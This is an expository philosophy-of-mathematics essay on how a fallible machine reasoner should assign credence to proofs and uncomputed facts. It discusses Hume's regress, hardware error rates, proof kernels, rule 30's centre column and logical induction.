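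Hume argued that short calculations can't all be certain if long ones aren't. A long addition is a series of small ones, so if each small one were certain, the total would be certain too, and nobody thinks it is. The probability axioms support his argument, because the probability that at least one step is wrong can't exceed the sum of the probabilities that each step is wrong. If the machine assigns a 1 per cent probability to an error somewhere in a proof of 10,000 steps, the probabilities of error it assigns to the separate steps must average at least one in a million.

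Some proofs can still be much more doubtful than others. *The Existential Risk of Math Errors* argues that proofs are unreliable in practice and that this puts an upper limit on confidence in any belief. A single limit for all beliefs seems too crude. As Hume noted, the probability of error depends on how intricate the question is, so mistakes in long research papers are poor evidence that we might be wrong about 2 + 2 = 4.

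### Proof as a physical process

In *Machines, Logic and Quantum Physics*, Deutsch, Ekert and Lupacchini (1999) applied a similar idea to computers. Nobody has checked on every calculation that a computer gives the same outputs as the abstract machine it is meant to embody, and anyone who could do so wouldn't need the computer. People trust it because they trust a theory of how its parts behave, and that theory came from conjecture and experiment. In their view, mathematical truth doesn't depend on physics, but all our knowledge of it does, and a proof is a physical process. *Constructor Theory* (2012) uses the name "mathematicians' misconception" for the opposite view, that what counts as a proof is independent of the laws of physics.

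They went further in discussing Turing's halting problem. They wrote that since no machine can decide for every program whether it will stop, the result can be viewed as a statement about the laws of physics. *Quantum Information Theory and the Foundations of Quantum Mechanics* objects that the properties such a machine would need are mathematically impossible, so nothing would count as building one, and no force prevents anyone from doing so. The Life board favours this objection, because Turing's limit applies to computers there as well as in our world, even though its physics is nothing like ours.

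Logic may settle what a valid proof is, but a reasoner still has to know something about the cells to know that a particular machine checked one. Even McCarthy's machine, which derives the history of its world from the rule and the initial board, relies on the assumption that nothing interfered with the derivation.

Deutsch and colleagues had another reason for calling proof a process. A quantum computer might one day prove a theorem by a route whose steps, written out, would fill the observable universe many times over, so no one could check them. The Life machine doesn't have this problem because it doesn't use quantum interference. They agree that a computer without interference can always keep a record of its steps for someone else to inspect.

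### How much doubt remains

*What is a Theorem?* (2017) distinguishes evidence for a claim from evidence that a proof of the claim exists. It treats the output "prime" from a probabilistic test as evidence that a proof exists. The word on the Life machine's display is evidence of the same kind. The truth of the theorem follows deductively from the existence of a proof, so the doubt is about whether we can infer from the display that a proof exists.

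Suppose the machine has credence 1/2 in a formula before the check. If the formula is true, the display has a 99 per cent chance of showing "proved", with the other 1 per cent covering breakdowns. If the formula is false, the display has a one in a million chance of showing "proved". That result is therefore 990,000 times as probable if the formula is true as if it is false. Seeing it raises the machine's odds on the formula from 1:1 to 990,000:1, so its credence that the formula is false falls to about one in a million.

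The starting credence matters too. If the machine's credence in the formula had started at one in a million, the same "proved" would raise it to just under 1/2. If a checker reports a proof of 0 = 1, its owner has a very good reason to look for a fault.

Repeating the check can reduce the doubt, but only if something differs between the runs. Because the world is deterministic, a machine that starts again from the same state in the same undisturbed surroundings must repeat the first run tick by tick, so the second run adds no information. A repeat helps guard against errors caused by things that vary between runs, such as stray gliders, and it helps more if it uses a different circuit.

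Suppose there is a one-in-a-billion probability that a design fault makes the display always show "proved", whatever the input, and that the runs are otherwise independent. The doubt remaining after a series of runs that all showed "proved" is then as follows.

| Runs, all showing "proved" | Doubt with no shared fault | Doubt with a possible shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 in a million | 1.0 in a million |
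| 2 | 1.0 in a trillion | 1.0 in a billion |
| 3 | 1.0 in 10¹⁸ | 1.0 in a billion |
| 1,000 | Practically none | 23 in a million |
| 2,000 | Practically none | 26 in 100 |

The shared fault sets a floor of about one in a billion, which the machine reaches at the second run. After that, more unanimous results should lower its confidence. A sound machine breaks down in 1 per cent of runs, so a thousand runs should include about ten breakdowns. A thousand perfect results are more like what a stuck display would produce. A better test would be for the machine to feed in some proofs it knows are invalid and see whether the display rejects them.

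Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, found this effect in several settings, including a police line-up. They assumed that the suspect was as likely to be guilty as innocent, took the error rates of witnesses from an experiment, and allowed a 1 per cent probability that the line-up was biased towards the suspect. No number of unanimous witnesses could then bring the probability of guilt to 95 per cent, and after the first three, each additional witness lowered it.

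### Errors in real machines

Cryptographers need very large prime numbers and often use the Rabin–Miller test to check whether a number is prime. Each round has a probability of at most 1/4 of passing a number that isn't prime, so 64 rounds bring the probability down to about 3 in 10³⁹. Gunn and colleagues pointed out that ordinary computers are far less reliable than that. In the machine code of a simple primality program, they found that the instructions for the two possible answers differed by a single bit. If a cosmic ray flips that bit, the program reports every odd number as prime. Using published error rates for memory, they estimated the probability of such a flip at 2.6 in 10¹³ over a month. Twenty-one rounds of Rabin–Miller already bring the test's own error below that, so the remaining 43 add very little reliability.

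*Primes in geometric series and finite permutation groups* (2020) agrees that in a long computation a hardware error is much more probable than an error of the test. It advises anyone in doubt to run the test again with new random numbers, which squares the probability of error. This is true of the test's own error, but no number of repeats will help if a flipped bit stays flipped.

Memory with built-in error checking is a better defence. A single extra bit can record whether a stretch of memory contains an odd or even number of 1s, which exposes any single flip. Gunn and colleagues calculate that checking the memory this way ten times a second reduces the monthly probability of an undetected flip to about 3 in 10³³. Hume noticed merchants doing something similar when they relied on the "artificial structure" of their accounts to catch mistakes a skilled accountant might miss.

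Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues estimated in *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (2025) that about one in every thousand chips in Google's data centres can silently corrupt data, meaning that a program finishes normally but gives a wrong output. Among processors already known to do this, the median rate was 820,000 wrong outputs per billion hours of checking, or about one every seven weeks. Multiplying the two figures gives roughly eight wrong outputs per ten million hours for a chip picked at random. The estimate is crude, because a median is not an average and few wrong outputs would happen to turn a bad proof into a "proved". But for a check that takes an hour, it suggests that one in a million was not an absurd figure.

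Mitra and colleagues also found that a bad chip goes wrong repeatedly, though not every time it runs the same program. A second run on the same chip is therefore not an independent test. The manufacturers couldn't reproduce any fault in 36 per cent of the chips that Google returned for detailed analysis.

A stray glider can cause errors in a Life computer, much as a cosmic ray can in a physical one, and a misplaced block can act like a manufacturing defect. Nobody has measured how often either would happen.

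The usual defence against design errors is to keep the part that must be correct small. Programs that search for proofs are long and complicated, so many proof assistants pass every inference through a short program called the kernel. HOL Light's kernel has only a few hundred lines, which one person can read in full. A mistake elsewhere in the system may prevent it from finding a proof, but it can't make a sound kernel accept a false theorem. Kernels can have mistakes too. Sozeau and colleagues reported in 2020 that, on average, one critical bug a year had turned up in Coq, a proof assistant with a larger and more complicated kernel.

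Using several different systems reduces the danger further. *Accepted proofs* (2023) considers it highly unlikely that they would all go wrong at the same point of a proof. It also describes how Thomas Nicely discovered in 1994, while calculating a constant from number theory, that Intel's Pentium chip made mistakes in division. But if someone types in the wrong theorem, even very different checkers will all correctly verify the wrong theorem.

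HOL4 checked the correctness proof for the Life circuit on an ordinary computer, so the proof depends on the same safeguards. People outside the board who rely on the proof face a problem similar to the machine's, since they also depend on a computer having run correctly.

### Does the doubt ever stop?

So far, Hume's argument leaves the machine with a small doubt, but he thought it should end by removing belief entirely. Having estimated how reliable our reasoning is, we must allow for error in that estimate, then for error in the allowance, and so on for ever. Each correction takes away some of the original belief, and Hume wrote that "no finite object can subsist under a decrease repeated in infinitum".

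This is mathematically wrong. If the first correction removes 1 percentage point, the second 0.5, the third 0.25 and so on, then together they remove 2 points, and the machine still has credence 0.98. The result depends on how quickly the corrections shrink. If every correction removed 1 per cent of the remaining belief, belief would fall below half after 69 rounds and eventually approach zero. If the corrections instead removed 1 per cent, then a half of 1 per cent, then a third of 1 per cent and so on, belief would also approach zero, but it would take about 10³⁰ rounds to fall by half.

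The later corrections may also be unnecessary. Suppose the machine puts its reliability at 99 per cent and then realises that this is only an estimate. If the true figure is equally likely to be 98.5 or 99.5 per cent, the average is still 99 per cent, and the machine has no reason to change its credence. It should lower its credence only if it has reason to think the estimate was too high, perhaps because it tested its circuits with the same faulty circuits. This reply does not affect Hume's first step, because a machine that starts from complete certainty can only have overestimated its reliability.

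Hume didn't think anyone would follow the regress to the end. He believed that after about two corrections the mind finds the exercise strained and unnatural, and that nature compels us to go on judging as it compels us to breathe. A machine might not have this protection, since the hundredth correction could be as easy for it as the first, but the arithmetic would save its beliefs.

Later philosophers were mostly unimpressed by the argument. According to *Scepticism with regard to Reason*, Thomas Reid attacked it but agreed with Hume that reason can't defend reason, and David Stove called it "one of the worst arguments ever to impose itself on a man of genius". Stove's verdict seems fair to the infinite regress but much too harsh on the claim that a fallible calculator should not be completely certain.

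### Are 0 and 1 probabilities?

Some people conclude that no reasoner should ever use credence one, and even that 0 and 1 are not probabilities at all. They argue this by expressing probabilities as odds. A probability of 0.9 is odds of 9 to 1, and 0.999 is odds of 999 to 1, but a probability of 1 corresponds to infinite odds. Evidence multiplies the odds, and if each piece multiplies them by a finite number, as each run of the checker does, no finite amount of evidence can make them infinite.

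They also object that credence one is irreversible, so a machine with credence one in a theorem would stay certain even if another checker found an invalid step in the only known proof. Another argument is that a reasoner who is right to be 99.9999 per cent confident should be able to make a million equally confident claims and expect to get about one wrong. Credence one would mean never being wrong, however many such claims the reasoner made.

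The argument from odds works only if the probability of a false "proved" is above zero, which is just what the two sides disagree about. If the display could never show "proved" for a false formula, a single "proved" would multiply the odds by infinity. The argument also doesn't show that a reasoner must start out uncertain of everything, since the axioms of probability themselves assign probability 1 to every logical truth.

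It is better to separate a theorem from the string of symbols that expresses it in the machine's memory. "The string at address 900 expresses a truth" is an empirical claim, because that address could have contained a different string. The axioms allow the machine to give this claim credence 0.999999, even while they require credence one in the theorem that the string expresses. Nearly every argument against certainty is a reason to doubt the claim about the string. But the machine has access to theorems only through strings, so in practice it has to act on its credence in that claim.

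The machine may be uncertain even about what the display shows. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey, who held that it was "probabilities all the way down", proposed a rule for such cases. The machine takes the credence it would have if the display showed "proved" and the credence it would have otherwise, and averages them, weighting each by how probable it now considers that reading. With the earlier numbers, the two credences are 0.999999 and about 0.01. If the machine is 99.9 per cent sure that the display showed "proved", its credence in the formula is about 0.999. Almost all of the remaining doubt is about whether it read the display correctly.

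### "I am reasoning now"

René Descartes looked for a belief that would hold even if a powerful being were deceiving him about everything else. He settled on his own existence, since he had to exist to be deceived. Perhaps the belief "I am reasoning now" would hold for the machine in the same way.

The stray glider cannot make the machine wrong in believing "I am reasoning now." It might leave those words on the display of a machine that has stopped reasoning, but then there would be no reasoner to be mistaken. Whenever a reasoner thinks the sentence in the course of reasoning, the sentence is true. The machine therefore has an infallible method for answering this one question, even though the answer is a contingent fact about the board. A theorem, by contrast, is necessarily true, but the machine can still be wrong about whether it has proved it.

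The word "reasoning" causes a problem, however. Reasoning on a Life board takes many ticks, and the board at any one tick is only an arrangement of live and dead cells. Suppose the board starts with the machine at the end of an argument, with all the earlier steps recorded in memory but none carried out. If the machine can have a complete thought at that moment, it thinks that it is reasoning when it has not yet done any. It is safer to claim only that some thinking is going on. The eighteenth-century writer Georg Christoph Lichtenberg suggested that Descartes should have said "it thinks", as we say "it rains", rather than "I think".

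This certainty is also of little use. A machine that makes a mistake on every line is still reasoning, so being certain that it is reasoning doesn't let the machine infer that its reasoning is correct, that it remembers the previous line accurately, or that any theorem is true.

### Which function do the cells compute?

The discussion so far has assumed that the machine is a proof checker. Saul Kripke's *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982) gives a reason to question this. Kripke imagines someone who has never added numbers as large as 57 and now calculates that 68 + 57 is 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" the person has always meant "quus", a function that agrees with addition when both numbers are less than 57 and otherwise gives 5. If so, the right answer is 5. Every sum the person has done so far fits both functions, so the sceptic asks what makes it true that the person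 meant addition.

People are disposed to make mistakes, and to die before they finish very long sums. So anyone who replies that the person was disposed to answer 125 needs a way to separate the dispositions that count from the errors, and they can't do this by defining errors as the answers that differ from addition.

Life machines raise the same problem. An eight-bit adder can hold numbers only up to 255, so given 200 and 100 it may output 44, because it drops the 256. We could describe it as adding incorrectly when the numbers get too big, or as correctly performing another operation, in which numbers start again from 0 after 255. The cells do the same thing under both descriptions. Similarly, a checker that accepts an invalid step only in formulas longer than a million symbols might be a faulty checker for arithmetic or a flawless one for a peculiar system of logic. Kripke argued that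 what any machine does counts as a breakdown only in relation to what its designer intended.

Myreen and Carneiro's theorem includes an exact rule for turning a board into a pattern of blocks and an exact rule for reading the answer back, which specifies one cell in each block and the ticks at which to look at it. Given those two rules, the pattern certainly computes Life. With different rules, the same cells would compute something else, and the theorem gives no reason to prefer one pair of rules to another. *Quantum Information Theory and the Foundations of Quantum Mechanics* makes a related criticism of Deutsch, arguing that the abstract machine gives the changes in a physical machine their mathematical meaning.

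Some readings are worse than others. A complicated enough code could turn the flickering of a blinker into a proof of any theorem, but the proof would then come from whoever wrote the code. The reading that Myreen and Carneiro use is simple, was fixed in advance, and works for every starting pattern. The machine's structure also limits which readings are reasonable. If a signal for "proved" makes other circuits store the formula and use it in later proofs, then the signal functions as acceptance in that machine, whatever an observer calls it.

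These considerations rule out the wildest interpretations, but they may not separate two functions that differ only on inputs too large for the machine to receive. This ambiguity doesn't affect the machine's verdicts on the proofs it can check. It does affect the claim that the machine was built correctly, because "correctly" refers to a specification. A copy of that specification in the machine's memory is another pattern of cells that the machine would have to interpret.

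## Betting on a cell that could be computed

Unlike a proof checker that is unsure of its own wiring, a reasoner halfway through a long calculation has no result yet, and it may have to act before it gets one. The cellular automaton rule 30 is a good test case because finding the state of a distant cell is simple but very slow.

### A column that looks random

Rule 30 runs on a single endless row of cells instead of a grid. Each cell's next state depends on its own state and those of its left and right neighbours. With 1 for live and 0 for dead, the rule is:

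new cell = left XOR (centre OR right)

OR gives 1 if at least one of its two inputs is 1, and XOR gives 1 if exactly one is. So if a cell and its right neighbour are both dead, the new cell copies the left neighbour's state. Otherwise it takes the opposite state.

Starting from one live cell, the first four rows are as follows, with the starting cell's column in the middle.

| Row | Cells | Centre cell |
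|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 0 0 1 0 0 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 0 1 1 1 0 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 1 1 0 0 1 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 1 0 1 1 1 1 | 1 |

In row 1, the centre cell and its right neighbour are both live, so the centre cell of row 2 takes the opposite state from the live left neighbour and is dead. In row 2, the centre cell and its right neighbour are both dead, so the centre cell of row 3 copies the left neighbour and is live.

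The pattern soon becomes irregular. MathWorld lists the numbers of live cells in the first nine rows as 1, 3, 3, 6, 4, 9, 5, 12 and 7. Stephen Wolfram, a physicist and software developer who has studied rule 30 for about forty years, is especially interested in the centre column. *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes* (Wolfram, 2019) reports that 500,025,038 of the column's first billion cells are live and 499,974,962 are dead. A billion tosses of a fair coin would give a difference at least that large about 11 per cent of the time. All 4,194,304 possible strings of 22 cells appear within the first 59 million cells. Wolfram's *A New Kind of Science* gives the longest run of identical cells in the first million as 22 live cells, close to what coin tosses would produce.

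If a board is running rule 30 from a single live cell, the state of the centre cell in row one trillion is a physical event on that board. It is also a mathematical fact, because it is the result of applying a formula a trillion times to a known starting row. The event is contingent and the mathematical fact is necessary, but a reasoner that is certain of the rule and the starting row must have the same credence in both. It can find the answer by calculating it or by waiting for the board to calculate it.

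What credence should it have in the meantime that the cell is live? Most people would say 1/2.

### What nobody has proved about the column

Wolfram offered $10,000 each for determining whether the centre column ever starts repeating, whether live and dead cells are equally common in it in the long run, and whether finding its nth cell takes an amount of work at least proportional to n. He suspects that the column never starts repeating and that the answer to the other two questions is yes. Running the rule directly to find the nth cell takes on the order of n² cell updates.

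All three questions were still open in September 2026. Erica Jen proved in 1986 that no two columns can both become periodic, which leaves open whether one can. Condrey (2026), in *Finite Configurations Cannot Generate a Constant Trace in Rule 30*, shows that no column can end up always live or always dead if the starting row has at least one live cell but only finitely many. No one has yet ruled out the next case, period two, in which the centre column would eventually alternate between live and dead for ever.

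Other recent work concerns the diagonals of the pattern, which become periodic. Nersissian (2026) proves in *Diagonal Periods and Newton Supports of Rules 30, 86 and 135* that their periods grow without limit further into the pattern. That doesn't answer the prize questions, because the centre column crosses a new diagonal at every step. *Diagonal Bases and Diagonal Periods of Elementary Cellular Automata* (2026) describes formulas that quickly give any cell on a fixed diagonal, but someone has to construct the formula first, and the paper proves no lower bound on the work needed to find a centre cell.

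A billion well-behaved cells are good evidence about the next few, but such evidence has misled people. Wolfram describes a four-colour cellular automaton whose centre column looks random for 251 steps and then stays the same for at least a million more. A standard estimate of how many primes lie below n is too high for every n anyone has checked, yet mathematicians have proved it is too low for some n below 10³¹⁷.

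Even a proof that live and dead cells are equally common would not show that 1/2 is the right credence. Another simple cellular automaton produces the Thue–Morse sequence in its centre column. The nth term of that sequence is 1 if n has an odd number of 1s in binary, so anyone who knows the formula can work out each term almost at once, even though exactly half the terms are 1 in the long run. A random starting row would make every later cell live with probability 1/2, but this does not justify the credence either, because, as *Symmetric Nonlinear Cellular Automata as Algebraic References for Rule 30* (2026) notes, the result does not apply to the column that grows from one live cell.

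### The case against one half

The axioms of probability don't allow credence 1/2 for a reasoner that knows the rule and the starting row. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) illustrates the problem with a digit of pi, and the same argument works for the cell. If the cell is live, that is a necessary truth, so every statement implies it, including 1 + 1 = 2. By the axioms, the reasoner must then be at least as sure that the cell is live as that 1 + 1 = 2, which requires credence 1. If the cell is dead, the same argument requires credence 0. The reasoner can't tell from the axioms which of the two numbers is correct.

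The usual defence of the axioms is a betting argument that Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti developed in the 1920s and 1930s. They treated a credence as a fair price. A reasoner with credence 1/2 that the cell is live will buy or sell, for 50 cents, a ticket that pays $1 if it is live. A bookmaker who has computed the cell's state buys a ticket if the cell is live and sells one if it is dead, making 50 cents either way at no risk.

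Philosophers call a set of bets that guarantees a loss a Dutch book. In the standard examples, the victim's credences conflict with each other. Someone who pays 60 cents for a ticket on rain and 60 cents for a ticket on no rain spends $1.20 for a certain return of $1. The bookmaker can sell both tickets without knowing anything about the weather, but has to know the answer to guarantee a profit from the reasoner's single credence about the cell. According to Garrabrant and colleagues, the philosopher Ellery Eells objected in 1990 that this makes the standard of avoiding Dutch books too strict, because a reasoner can meet it only by knowing every logical fact that any bookmaker might know.

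A bookmaker who has peeked at a tossed coin can also take money without risk from someone whose credence in heads is 1/2, and nobody concludes that 1/2 was irrational. Defenders of the axioms can answer that the coin might have landed the other way, so the bookmaker's bet loses in some possible world. There is no such world for the cell. This difference is real, but it doesn't help the reasoner, which can't tell which of the two outcomes is impossible. The bet on the cell seems to show that a reasoner can lose money by betting against someone better informed, which is equally true of the coin.

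The bookmaker also has to pay to compute the cell. Running the rule to reach row one trillion takes roughly 10²⁴ updates. If one cent pays for 10¹⁷ updates, the calculation costs $100,000, and the bookmaker profits only if the reasoner will trade more than 200,000 tickets. A reasoner that keeps its bets small is therefore unlikely to be exploited this way.

### Omniscience as something to approach

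Those who regard omniscience as an ideal can say that the reasoner should get as close to it as possible. The ideal credence for the cell is 0 or 1, but it is not obvious how to measure closeness to it. A credence of 1/2 is always off by 1/2, while a credence of 1 is either exactly right or off by 1. Over many cells of which half are live, the average squared error is 0.25 for a credence of 1/2 and 0.5 for a credence of 1, so 1/2 is better. If we measure plain distance instead, the two policies tie. Both comparisons also average over cells that might be live or dead for all the reasoner knows, and the ideal excludes that kind of ignorance.

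The ideal credence is computable for a single cell but not for arithmetic as a whole. In *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026) examine probability functions that give probability 1 to every truth of arithmetic, an approach that the logicians Haim Gaifman and Marc Snir developed in 1982. Such a function would give probability 1 to exactly the true sentences of arithmetic, so a formula that defined it would also define arithmetical truth. Alfred Tarski proved that no formula of arithmetic can do that. Mercier and colleagues then relax the requirement from truth to provability, which makes the probabilities definable but still not computable.

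A program can sometimes produce better and better guesses that approach a quantity it can never compute exactly. But Will Sawin and Abram Demski proved in 2013 that no program can do even this for the probabilities of Hutter and colleagues, which confirm every universal law.

### Requiring less logic

In 1967 the philosopher Ian Hacking proposed that people's credences need only respect the logical implications they know about. The reasoner may then have credence 1/2 until it finishes the calculation, when it must move to 0 or 1. This fits how mathematicians treat conjectures, and it does not fault the reasoner for losing to a bookmaker who knows more logic. But it sets no standard for the credence before the calculation is done, so a reasoner with an arbitrary credence of 0.01 would satisfy it as well as one with 1/2. Garrabrant and colleagues make this complaint about all proposals of this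 kind.

In 1983, Daniel Garber proposed an explanation of how a fact that everybody already knows can raise their credence in a theory. Astronomers had known for decades about an oddity in Mercury's orbit when Einstein showed that general relativity accounted for it, yet the oddity was strong evidence for the theory. Garber's answer was that scientists had learned that the theory implies the oddity. He treated "the theory implies the oddity" as a sentence with its own probability, which could be below 1. His reasoners are omniscient only about truth-functional logic, the part that deals with words such as "and", "or" and "not".

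Omniscience about truth-functional logic is still a demanding requirement for a reasoner betting on Rule 30, because the rule is itself truth-functional. The history leading to row one trillion involves roughly 10²⁴ applications of the rule, each a statement about four cells linked by OR and XOR. A reasoner that was certain of all these statements and met the requirement would already know the state of the distant cell. It can keep a credence of 1/2 only by treating "the rule makes this cell live" as a single unanalysed sentence and leaving out the individual steps, which it has to include again once it starts calculating.

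### Probabilities for a limited thinker

The statistician I. J. Good pointed out in 1950 that coherent probabilities require omniscience. He later argued that we also need "dynamic" probabilities, which can change through thought alone. In chess, for example, whether White can force a win from a given position is a logical fact, but a player's estimate of it rises and falls as they analyze the board, even though they receive no new information from outside. If the reasoner found a partial shortcut for rule 30, its credence would change in the same way.

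Gaifman returned to the problem in 2004 and proposed a way for a reasoner with limited deductive resources to assign probabilities to arithmetical statements. The probability axioms apply within a limited set of sentences, and the reasoner has to respect only the logical relations it can establish within that set.

This could permit 1/2 if, for example, the stock covers only the ten rows before the cell. The cell's state depends on 21 cells in the first of those rows, and the reasoner may regard all 2²¹ arrangements of them as equally probable. Because of the XOR, changing the leftmost of the 21 always changes the final cell, so exactly half of the arrangements make it live. Credence 1/2 is then consistent with every axiom. It conflicts with them only if the stock extends back to row 0, and the reasoner can't handle such a stock anyway.

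This seems to me the most natural explanation of why 1/2 is reasonable, but it depends on an assumption that the axioms don't supply. The reasoner got 1/2 by treating the arrangements as equally probable, and another reasoner with the same stock could weight them differently without breaking any rule.

### One kind of uncertainty or two?

A more radical proposal is that logical and physical uncertainty are the same thing. Because a coin obeys physical laws, a toss repeated exactly would land the same way every time. People still give heads a probability of 1/2 because they group the toss with all the others they know just as much about, and about half of those land heads. Similarly, the centre cell in row one trillion belongs with all the other centre cells the reasoner hasn't computed. If about half of those are live, the reasoner's credence that this one is live should be 1/2. The row number,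 like the date of a coin toss, makes no difference until the reasoner learns something about that row in particular.

On this view, the bookmaker who has computed the cell is in the same position as the one who has peeked at the coin. The proposal also matches how people guess an unknown digit of pi. Its main difficulty is choosing the group. The choice can change the answer for rule 150, a relative of rule 30 with a much more regular pattern. Wolfram gives a formula for the column next to its centre. Counting the starting row as the first, the nth cell is live if n, written in binary, ends in an odd number of zeros.

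| What the reasoner has noticed | Credence that the cell in row 1,000,000 is live |
|---|---|
| A third of the cells in the column are live | 1/3 |
| Live cells occur only in even-numbered rows | 2/3 |
| The formula | 0 |

One million in binary ends in six zeros, so the cell is dead. Each of the three credences is reasonable for someone who has noticed only that much, and supporters of the proposal can accept them all. But the proposal doesn't cover how to look for such patterns, or how long to look before settling for a frequency.

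The reasoner also hasn't seen the cells in its group, so it has to estimate their frequency from cells it has computed. For other questions, it is hard to find a group. "Does the centre column of rule 30 ever start repeating?" is about a single column, and it is unclear which other questions the reasoner knows as much about. Even if the two kinds of uncertainty follow the same mathematics, they differ in practice, because thinking harder will settle the cell but not a coin under a cup.

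### A market in sentences

Logical induction, the method of Garrabrant and colleagues, uses a crowd of imaginary traders to find patterns. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) presents the definitions more briefly.

Time is divided into numbered days, which are steps of a calculation. Each day, the reasoner publishes a list of sentences with a price between 0 and 1 for each. A sentence's price is both the reasoner's credence in it and the cost in dollars of a ticket that pays $1 if the sentence is true. Any sentence not on the list has price 0. Meanwhile, a slow theorem prover adds to a collection of proved sentences.

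A trader is a rule that responds to each day's prices with orders to buy and sell. Garrabrant and colleagues call a trader efficient if a program can work out its strategy for day n in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n² or n¹⁰. The orders must also change continuously with the prices. For example, a trader can't buy 100 tickets at any price below 50 cents and switch to selling 100 at 50 cents, but it can buy gradually fewer as the price rises towards 50 cents.

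We decide whether a trader is beating the market by valuing its tickets every day in every way that fits what the theorem prover has proved so far. Suppose a trader has bought 1,000 tickets at 50 cents on cells whose states remain unproved. It has lost $500 in the worst case and gained $500 in the best case. A trader exploits the market if its possible gains grow without limit while its possible losses never exceed some fixed amount. Buying more and more tickets on unproved cells doesn't qualify, because the possible losses grow too.

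A trader can sometimes guarantee a profit without waiting for a proof. If tickets on "the cell is live" and "the cell is not live" cost 40 cents each, a trader can buy both for 80 cents. One of them must pay $1, so the trader gains 20 cents before anyone computes the cell. If such mispricing continued, the trader could repeat this every day and gain without limit.

A logical inductor is a computable sequence of prices that no efficient trader can exploit. This rightly weakens the old betting argument, which required the reasoner to be safe from a bookmaker who knows everything. The reasoner now has to be safe only from bookmakers who use efficient strategies, and it may lose some money to them as long as the losses don't go on for ever.

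### How the prices are found

Garrabrant and colleagues proved that logical inductors exist by describing a program that computes one. Its basic trick is to choose prices at which a given trader would make no trade. Suppose two traders bet on the same cell. At a price of p dollars, the first orders 6 × (0.6 − p) tickets and the second orders 3 × (0.3 − p), where a negative order is a sale. At 50 cents, the first buys 0.6 of a ticket and the second sells 0.6 of a ticket. Their orders cancel, so a single trader who combined both strategies would make no trade.

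The smoothness requirement ensures that such a price exists. If the combined trader wanted to buy at every price below 50 cents and sell at every price of 50 cents or more, no price would satisfy it. With smooth orders, a fixed-point theorem guarantees suitable prices for all the relevant sentences at once, and the program can search for a close approximation.

The program combines a list of all efficient traders into one supertrader, which takes more of them into account each day. Each trader has a limited budget, which caps its losses. The program sets each day's prices so that the supertrader can gain almost nothing, and the permitted gains shrink so fast that they never total more than $1. If any trader on the list could exploit the market, the supertrader would also make unlimited gains. Its gains can't exceed $1, so no trader on the list can exploit the market.

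Traders with a good record have more money to bet, so they influence the prices more. If an efficient trader can profit steadily from a pattern in the cells, that trader grows richer until the prices reflect the pattern.

### What a logical inductor learns

The price of each sentence settles to a limit. If a price kept swinging between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could profit forever by buying low and selling high. The limiting prices also obey the probability axioms and equal 1 for every sentence the theorem prover's axioms imply. So these reasoners approach the ideal of logical omniscience, in the sense of certainty about everything provable. No program can compute the limiting prices exactly, which fits the result of Mercier and colleagues. Each day's prices are computable but don't fully obey the probability axioms.

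The theorem on provable sentences is stronger, because it concerns prices set before the proofs are found. If an efficient program can write down the nth sentence in a sequence of provable sentences, the price of the nth sentence on day n approaches $1 as n grows. For example, every cell in the centre column of rule 150 is live, so the nth sentence could be "the centre cell in row 2ⁿ is live". Simulating that many rows takes about 4ⁿ updates, far too many for an efficient trader, but the trader can buy these tickets whenever they are cheap and wait for the theorem prover to settle them. If it limits how many unsettled tickets it holds, it makes unlimited profits at limited risk unless the price rises towards $1.

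An efficient trader can compute rule 30's centre cell in row n on day n, because n² updates is a polynomial amount of work. By this theorem, the prices of sentences about these cells must therefore approach 0 or 1 in line with the truth, so a logical inductor cannot keep pricing them all at 50 cents. Lasting uncertainty is possible only if the row number grows faster, as when we ask about row 2ⁿ on day n.

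The theorem on pseudorandom sequences covers such cases. A sequence of sentences is pseudorandom with frequency p if the proportion of true sentences approaches p in the whole sequence and in every infinite subsequence that an efficient rule could select, even a rule that uses the market's own prices. If the axioms can prove or refute each sentence in such a sequence, and an efficient program can write the sentences down, then the price of the nth sentence on day n approaches p. So if the centre cells in rows 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on are pseudorandom with frequency 1/2, the inductor's credence in them approaches 1/2. A credence of 1/2 is no longer ruled out, and a trader could exploit prices that approached any other limit.

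Nobody has proved that these cells are pseudorandom, and favourable answers to Wolfram's questions wouldn't prove it. A proof that live and dead cells are equally common in the whole column wouldn't show whether they are equally common in rows 2, 4, 8 and so on. If someone proved that computing the nth cell takes work at least proportional to n, then no efficient trader could compute all the cells in those rows, but one might still guess 60 per cent of them correctly.

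Some sentences are never proved or refuted, and it is a theorem that the limiting price of each is strictly between 0 and 1. Suppose a Life pattern lives for ever but the theorem prover's axioms can't establish this. The price of "this pattern never dies out" may rise as the ticks pass, but it will level off below 1, even though the sentence is true and the price of each of its instances, such as "the pattern is alive at tick 5,000", ends up at 1.

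That caution is partly unavoidable. The probabilities of Hutter and colleagues approach certainty in a universal claim as every instance is seen to be true, which one might want from any reasoner. But Garrabrant and colleagues note that no computable method can do this while also approaching credences that obey the axioms. Logical inductors are computable and do approach such credences, so they give up certainty about universal claims. They can also have reasonable credences in sentences about their own prices, which risk paradox.

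### What the theorems leave open

Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge their program's drawbacks. It wastes resources, and they call it "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". It also spreads its computation over every sentence in the language, so a reasoner that wants to know about one cell in row one trillion can't direct it to concentrate on that cell.

The protection against bookmakers is also limited. A trader that takes n¹⁰⁰ steps counts as efficient, although no real machine could run it for long. But an opponent who can use more than polynomial time may still be able to compute the cells in rows 2, 4, 8 and so on, and win money from the inductor for ever. On a Life board, such an opponent would need only a much faster or larger machine to compute the rows that are actually bet on.

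Recent work has not removed these limits. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* looks for a more accessible inductive logic but does not find a computable one. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction for mathematicians, still presents logical induction as one way to assign something like probabilities to unproved statements.

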